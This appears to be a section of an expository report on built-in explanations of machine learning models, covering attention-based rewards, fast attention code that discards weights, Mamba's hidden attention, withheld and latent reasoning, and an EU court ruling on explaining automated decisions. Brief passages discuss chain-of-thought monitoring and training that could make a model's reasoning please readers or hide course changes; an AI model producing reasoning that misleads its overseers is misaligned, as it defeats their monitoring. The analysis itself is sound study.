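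Later methods reward different things. *GRIT* (2026) combines an attention reward with a rule that blocks learning from words whose attention patterns suggest they are no longer based on the image. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) describes the reward in an earlier system, Saliency-R1, which traces attention from the answer through the reasoning to the image. This calculation includes the content as well as the weights, so it comes closer to measuring contribution. Saliency-R1 then rewards the share that falls inside a marked box, which again compares the model's evidence with what a person or program marked as relevant. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) uses a reward model that scores attention and other internal signals directly.

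### Rewarding influence on the answer

The most direct approach is to reward the model when its answer depends on the written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty proposed dropping a random step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. In a trial with 200 mathematics problems and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this gave an average reward of −0.14, compared with −0.34 for a correctness reward alone. That comparison shows little, because the new method includes an extra reward for changed answers, and they did not measure whether the trained model's answers needed the steps. A model could also learn to give fragile answers that change when any sentence is missing.

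*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler intervention on text-only problems. The program lowers the model's attention to every token of its reasoning, then gradually restores it over 200 optimization steps to bring back the probability of the correct answer. The tokens that matter are those that need their attention restored, and the reward is meant to favour reasoning with many of them. However, the published formula assigns 1 to a token that stays fully suppressed and 0 to one that regains all its attention, the reverse of this description. Either the formula has a sign error or the training rewarded something else.

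Compared with training on correctness alone, the method shortened the reasoning of Llama 3.2 3B by 44% on school mathematics and by 46% on MMLU, a set of questions from many subjects. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.0% to 89.6% on mathematics and from 78.5% to 78.6% on MMLU. The model had four attempts at each question, so these accuracy figures could hide a loss on the first attempt. In mathematics, the shortened reasoning contained a larger share of numbers and symbols and fewer filler words.

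Shorter reasoning is easier to read, but Höth and colleagues say that influence on the answer is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they leave testing faithfulness to future work. They also warn that the reward may suppress remarks such as "Wait, let me rethink", in which a model abandons a wrong path. A reader would then see a clean derivation with no sign that the model had changed course.

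## When these outputs cannot be supplied or read, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can test or improve a built-in explanation only if they can obtain it. Many systems in everyday use have no attention weights, graph paths or written reasoning. Others compute them but then discard them, or their providers withhold them from users. Even a complete output may be too large or too misleading to read correctly.

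### Attention code that discards its weights

A transformer uses attention weights for every token it processes, but the fastest code never holds all of them at once. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, which addresses a bottleneck in GPUs, the chips that run most large neural networks. An A100 GPU has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory and a tiny on-chip memory that is about ten times as fast. Standard attention code writes a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, to main memory. It reads the table back to apply softmax, writes a table of weights, and reads that back to mix the values. Moving these tables takes more time than the arithmetic.

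FlashAttention processes the text in blocks that fit in on-chip memory. Each softmax weight depends on a sum over all the tokens, which isn't complete until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps running totals and divides at the end.

In the phrase "what a waste" from the start of this report, the scores were 1, 0 and 3, and the contents were 0.5, 0.1 and −3. If the first block contains "what a", the exponentials of its scores add up to 2.72 + 1.00 = 3.72, and its contents multiplied by those exponentials add up to 1.46. The second block, "waste", adds 20.09 to the first total and −60.26 to the second. Dividing −58.80 by 23.80 gives −2.47, the same result as before. The real program also rescales the totals along the way to keep the numbers from growing too large. It never needs the weights 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844 all at once, and by the end it has discarded the scores for "what a".

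In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention cut data traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It did more arithmetic than the standard version, because training needs the attention weights a second time and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. The model's output is the same apart from rounding, so developers lose only the stored table of weights, which could have been used to draw a heatmap.

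### What current libraries return

According to *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), FlashAttention-style code is now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models for many users at once. Popular programming libraries also encourage the use of fast code. PyTorch's documentation for its standard attention layer, *MultiheadAttention*, tells programmers to switch off the return of weights for the best performance. If they leave it on, the layer returns weights averaged over all heads unless they ask for separate ones. In the library described in Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, PyTorch's fast function is the default, and returning weights is optional for any attention function a programmer adds.

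A request for attention weights may return nothing. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) had to load its protein models in the slower "eager" mode to get them. *AudioTETRIS* (2026), which uses attention to decide which parts of a sound recording a model can skip, switches to eager mode only in the layers where it needs weights. Eager mode's extra memory traffic takes time that doesn't show up in a count of arithmetic operations.

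Some projects don't need the full table of weights. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses only the total attention each token receives, which takes less space than the layer's existing output. Its developers knew of no fast attention code that supplies this total. The FlexAttention library returns the logarithm of the softmax sum, which is enough to recover any single weight from its score. For "what a waste", the softmax sum is 23.80 and its logarithm is 3.17. The score for "waste" is 3, so its weight is exp(3 − 3.17), or 0.844.

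Another workaround recovers the weights from the fast code's normal output. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) runs the attention step again with the same queries and keys, but replaces the values with ones at the positions of interest and zeros elsewhere. If the values for "what a waste" become 0, 0 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.844, which is the weight on "waste".

Blum and colleagues changed the fast code to export only weights above a chosen threshold. Their version compares each weight with the tokens processed so far, keeps the candidates, and checks them again at the end. With a threshold of 0.5, "what" would qualify after the first block, where its share is 2.72/3.72 = 0.73, and drop out once "waste" has reduced it to 0.114. The method can't miss a weight above the threshold, because later tokens can only lower a share. With a threshold of 0.01, each head can export at most 100 weights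 per token, however long the text is. The export leaves out the many small weights, which can matter when there are thousands of them.

A developer who runs the model can usually get its attention weights, though this takes some time and programming. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't, because the provider's interface returns text and not the model's internal values.

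### The cost of keeping every weight

Storage becomes a serious problem only for someone who wants to keep every attention weight. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the full attention matrices for a text of 32,768 tokens take up about 2.2 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight.

| What someone keeps | Number of weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All layers and heads, whole text | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 terabytes |
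| One layer, whole text | 34.4 billion | 69 gigabytes |
| All layers and heads, one new token | 33.6 million | 67 megabytes |
| One averaged heatmap, one new token | 32,768 | 66 kilobytes |

The full tables take up 2.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 28 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. In a language model that attends only to earlier tokens, nearly half of the entries are zeros, and leaving them out would reduce the total to about 1.1 terabytes. But the tables also grow as the model generates text, and an answer of 2,000 tokens would add at least 134 gigabytes.

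*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) deals with reasoning of this length in models that process images. Its method stores attention weights mainly from layers 11 to 20, which contributed most in its developers' tests, and uses standard attention only where text attends to the image. This works because the developers decided beforehand what they wanted to see. If someone asks about a decision months later, the provider can rerun the computation only if it has kept the input, the generated text and the exact version of the model. These take up far less space than the attention weights, but the provider has to plan to keep them.

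### Trees without attention

Other models have no attention weights to store. A single decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a case, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, and the sequence of results is a readable built-in explanation. XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, adds up the outputs of many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If a model has 300 trees and each applies six tests, one prediction involves 1,800 results. Each result is readable, but together they are no easier to follow than a neural network.

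In *Empowering recommender systems using automatically generated Knowledge Graphs and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Verma, Sarkar and colleagues built two systems that recommend educational articles to subscribers of a large financial services company, using records of 463 subscribers from 2019. The first is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to walk through a knowledge graph, much like PGPR, the product recommender from 2019. The second is an XGBoost model that receives the graph only as lists of numbers that give each entity's position in a learned space.

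The walking agent can show a path from the subscriber to an article they clicked on, and from there through a shared topic or product to the recommended article. XGBoost produces no such path, so Verma and colleagues used two post-hoc methods, SHAP and ELI5, to rank the features the model relied on. Eight of ELI5's top ten features were coordinates of the learned vectors, with names like "kg_14" and "kg_3", and no subscriber or employee could say what they stand for. Both rankings also describe the model's average behaviour, not the reason for a single recommendation.

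With the same graph and the same kind of vectors, the agent scored 43.8% on mean average precision and XGBoost 34.5%. The paper's abstract reports a lead of 13.4 points, but that is over an XGBoost model without the graph. The published table gives XGBoost a recall of 74%, which would mean that its ten recommendations included 74% of all relevant articles. Judging by the agent's figures, however, a typical subscriber had about 24 relevant articles, so ten recommendations could cover only about 41% of them. The precision and recall figures in XGBoost's row are therefore probably swapped. If so, about 74% of XGBoost's recommendations were relevant, compared with 61% of the agent's, and the agent did better only at putting relevant articles near the top.

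The paths also have limits. As in PGPR, the agent displays the most probable path but ranks the articles by a separate score. The data contain only 66 different articles, so a shared topic or a frequent word probably connects many pairs of them.

### Decisions that the graph doesn't cover

A graph path can include only what is in the graph. Verma and colleagues built their graph from the company's records and the text of the articles, and its entities include subscribers, articles, topics, products and tags. If the graph has no entity for retirement plans, no path can show that an article suits someone because they are about to retire. The agent may still reach the article through a shared product tag, and a reader would then think the tag was the reason.

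Many decisions have no suitable graph. A tumour's shape on a scan and the tone of a film review, for example, aren't chains of named relations. Engineers could build a second model to name an image's features and link them in a graph, but any error in that model's labels would carry over into the explanation.

### Hidden attention in state-space models

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, compete with transformers on long texts because their cost grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. They read tokens in order and carry a state of fixed size. For one channel (a single coordinate of the token vectors), the state h and the output y at step t are

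h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the input, A_t sets how much of the old state survives, B_t how much of the new token enters, and C_t how the model reads the state. In Mamba, all three depend on the text.

The model computes no weight for a pair of tokens. But Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that one can work out such weights by substituting each step into the next. The output at position i is then a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point, and the weight on token j is

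C_i × (A_i × … × A_{j+1}) × B_j

In words, it is how strongly token j entered the state, times the share that survived until step i, times how strongly the model reads the state at that step. The next table gives an invented example for the output at the third token, with C_3 = 2, A_2 = 0.9 and A_3 = 0.5.

| Token | Input x | B | Share surviving | Hidden weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
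| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, the same result the step-by-step formulas give. Because Mamba has no softmax, its hidden weights can be negative and don't sum to 1, unlike ordinary attention weights. They therefore have a sign, which a transformer's heatmap lacks, but Ali and colleagues removed it by taking absolute values when they drew the tables.

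The equation is exact only for one channel of one layer. Before this step, Mamba mixes each token with its neighbours, and afterwards it multiplies the result by a gate, which can shrink a large contribution to almost nothing. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that later researchers identified the gate and two other components as theoretical obstacles to explaining these models. Writing out the hidden weights also requires a table entry for every pair of tokens, which loses the efficiency that makes state-space models attractive.

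Ali and colleagues tested their maps on image classifiers by blacking out pixels, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points higher the average accuracy was when the least relevant pixels were blacked out first. A larger difference is better.

| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 16.8 | 20.1 |
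| Rollout across layers | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 23.0 | 32.7 |

Mamba's hidden attention was about as informative as a transformer's attention when rollout combined the layers, but clearly worse when both used gradients. Ali and colleagues caution that these results don't show which kind of model is more explainable, because Mamba may react more strongly to black patches of any kind. The results do show that the hidden weights contain useful information, though the weights also have the same weaknesses as the transformer maps they match.

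Some linear-attention designs also never compare a query with a single earlier token, because they replace softmax with a function that lets the model add up all earlier keys and values in one running total. A programmer can calculate those comparisons afterwards, but in designs without normalization the results also need not be positive or sum to 1.

A model may also have attention that its published code doesn't expose, as with the chest X-ray model CheXagent. Sadanandan and Behzadan could still test the model by covering parts of the image, because this requires only its answers.

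### Adding an explanation by retraining

An owner with the data can often train a system that supplies the missing output. A company can replace XGBoost with an agent that walks through a graph, add an attention layer to a text classifier, or train a language model to write its reasoning before it answers. In each case training changes the parameters, so the explanation applies to the new model rather than the original.

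If a bank retrains its credit model to show reasons, a customer whom the old model rejected can't learn why from the new one. Suppose the two models agree on 98% of 10,000 past applications. For the other 200, the new model would explain a decision the bank didn't make. Even for the 9,800 matching decisions, the two models' reasons may differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 film-review models, for example, predicted equally well with almost entirely different attention weights.

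The bank could instead freeze the old model and train a separate module to produce reasons for that model's decisions. The decisions would not change, but because the module plays no part in making them, its output would be a post-hoc explanation.

### Reasoning text that the provider keeps

Some language models write out their reasoning, but their providers may withhold it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it decided not to show users the raw reasoning. It wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Showing the reasoning could weaken that advantage because a rival can train a model to imitate it.

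The other large providers also moved toward showing summaries instead of full reasoning during 2025. Anthropic released the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but returned only a summary for the Claude 4 models in May. A different model writes that summary, and customers still pay for the full text they don't see. Google's interface for Gemini offered summaries on request, as did OpenAI's. Users of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 can still read the full reasoning.

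A summary of a model's reasoning text is further from the computation than the text itself, and it can lose details. If a model mentions a decisive cue in 80% of its reasoning texts, and the summaries keep that mention 70% of the time, users learn of the cue in 56% of cases. When a summary omits the cue, someone outside the company can't tell whether the reasoning text omitted it too. But withholding the text removes one incentive to train the model to write reasoning that pleases customers. Such training could make the text less informative for the company's own safety staff.

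### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models replace part of the written reasoning with vectors, which is called latent reasoning. At each step, an ordinary language model converts its final internal vector into a token, then takes that token as its next input. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta described a method called Coconut that uses the vector itself as the next input. During training, they gradually replaced written reasoning steps with these vectors.

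With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut answered 97.0% of questions correctly on a logic task that requires planning, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics (34.1% against 42.9%). A vector can carry more information than a single token, and Hao and colleagues suggest it lets the model keep several possible next steps open at once.

The model uses the vectors to produce its answer, so they meet the causal part of Gao and colleagues' criterion for intrinsic explanations, but nobody can read them. Researchers can check which words a vector most resembles, but that translation is itself a post-hoc explanation and would need the same tests as any other.

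### Too many maps to read

The imagined model with 32 layers and 32 heads produces 1,024 attention tables for each input. State-space models have even more. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba image model, which has 384 channels per layer, with a transformer that has three heads per layer. Each channel's table is also a sum of several others, one for each number in its state, which brings the total to roughly a thousand times that of a transformer. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) presents the larger number as an advantage because it allows finer tracking of how one token influences another. But a person who wants one reason for one answer mainly has more tables to choose from.

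A single heatmap depends on several such choices. For their chest X-ray audit, Sadanandan and Behzadan took the attention from the last word of the question to the image, averaged it over all heads and over layers 10 to 20, and for one of their tests kept only the top tenth of the image. A model with 32 layers has 528 possible ranges of adjacent layers, and the heads can also be combined in different ways. An analyst who tries several combinations and shows the map that best matches a doctor's expectations has selected for plausibility, perhaps unintentionally. Analysts can reduce this risk by fixing their choices before looking at the results or by reporting how the map changes across layers.

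### How people misread reasoning text

Written reasoning doesn't require choosing a map, but readers may still be unable to tell from the text what the model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested part of this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They measured how altering a model's earlier steps changed its later ones, then asked people which step had influenced a later one.

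Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. They would have scored about the same by knowing one answer in twenty and guessing the rest. On questions where participants largely agreed with one another, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time, so individual carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low score. Participants shared an idea of how the argument worked, but that idea was mostly wrong about the model.

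The result depends on how well the experiment measured influence, since altering one of two overlapping steps may change nothing. The study also concerns the links between steps, not the final answer. Still, it undermines the common practice of reading a model's argument, finding the step that seems decisive and assuming that the model depended on it. A reader can check whether the argument is valid without knowing which steps the model depended on, but to find out what the model would do if one fact were different, they would have to change that fact and run the model again.

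### A formula is not an explanation in EU law

For some automated decisions, the law requires an explanation that people can understand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company's fully automated decision seriously affects them. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer not creditworthy enough.

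The Court held that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't achieve this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to help someone contest the decision. By that standard, a company could hand over 2.2 terabytes of attention weights, or all 1,800 answers from an XGBoost model, without explaining the decision. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

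The Court also required the explanation to cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A readable explanation that omits the decisive factor would not meet this requirement. The ruling therefore requires something close to faithfulness as well as readability.

The Court suggested, as one option, telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell a customer that it would have offered the contract if they had missed one payment instead of three. It can find this out by running the model again with altered data, even if the model has no attention weights and writes no reasoning. But as with other removal tests, the results can mislead when reasons overlap. If low income and missed payments would each have led to a refusal on its own, a customer who is told only the effect of changing each one separately could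 conclude that neither mattered.
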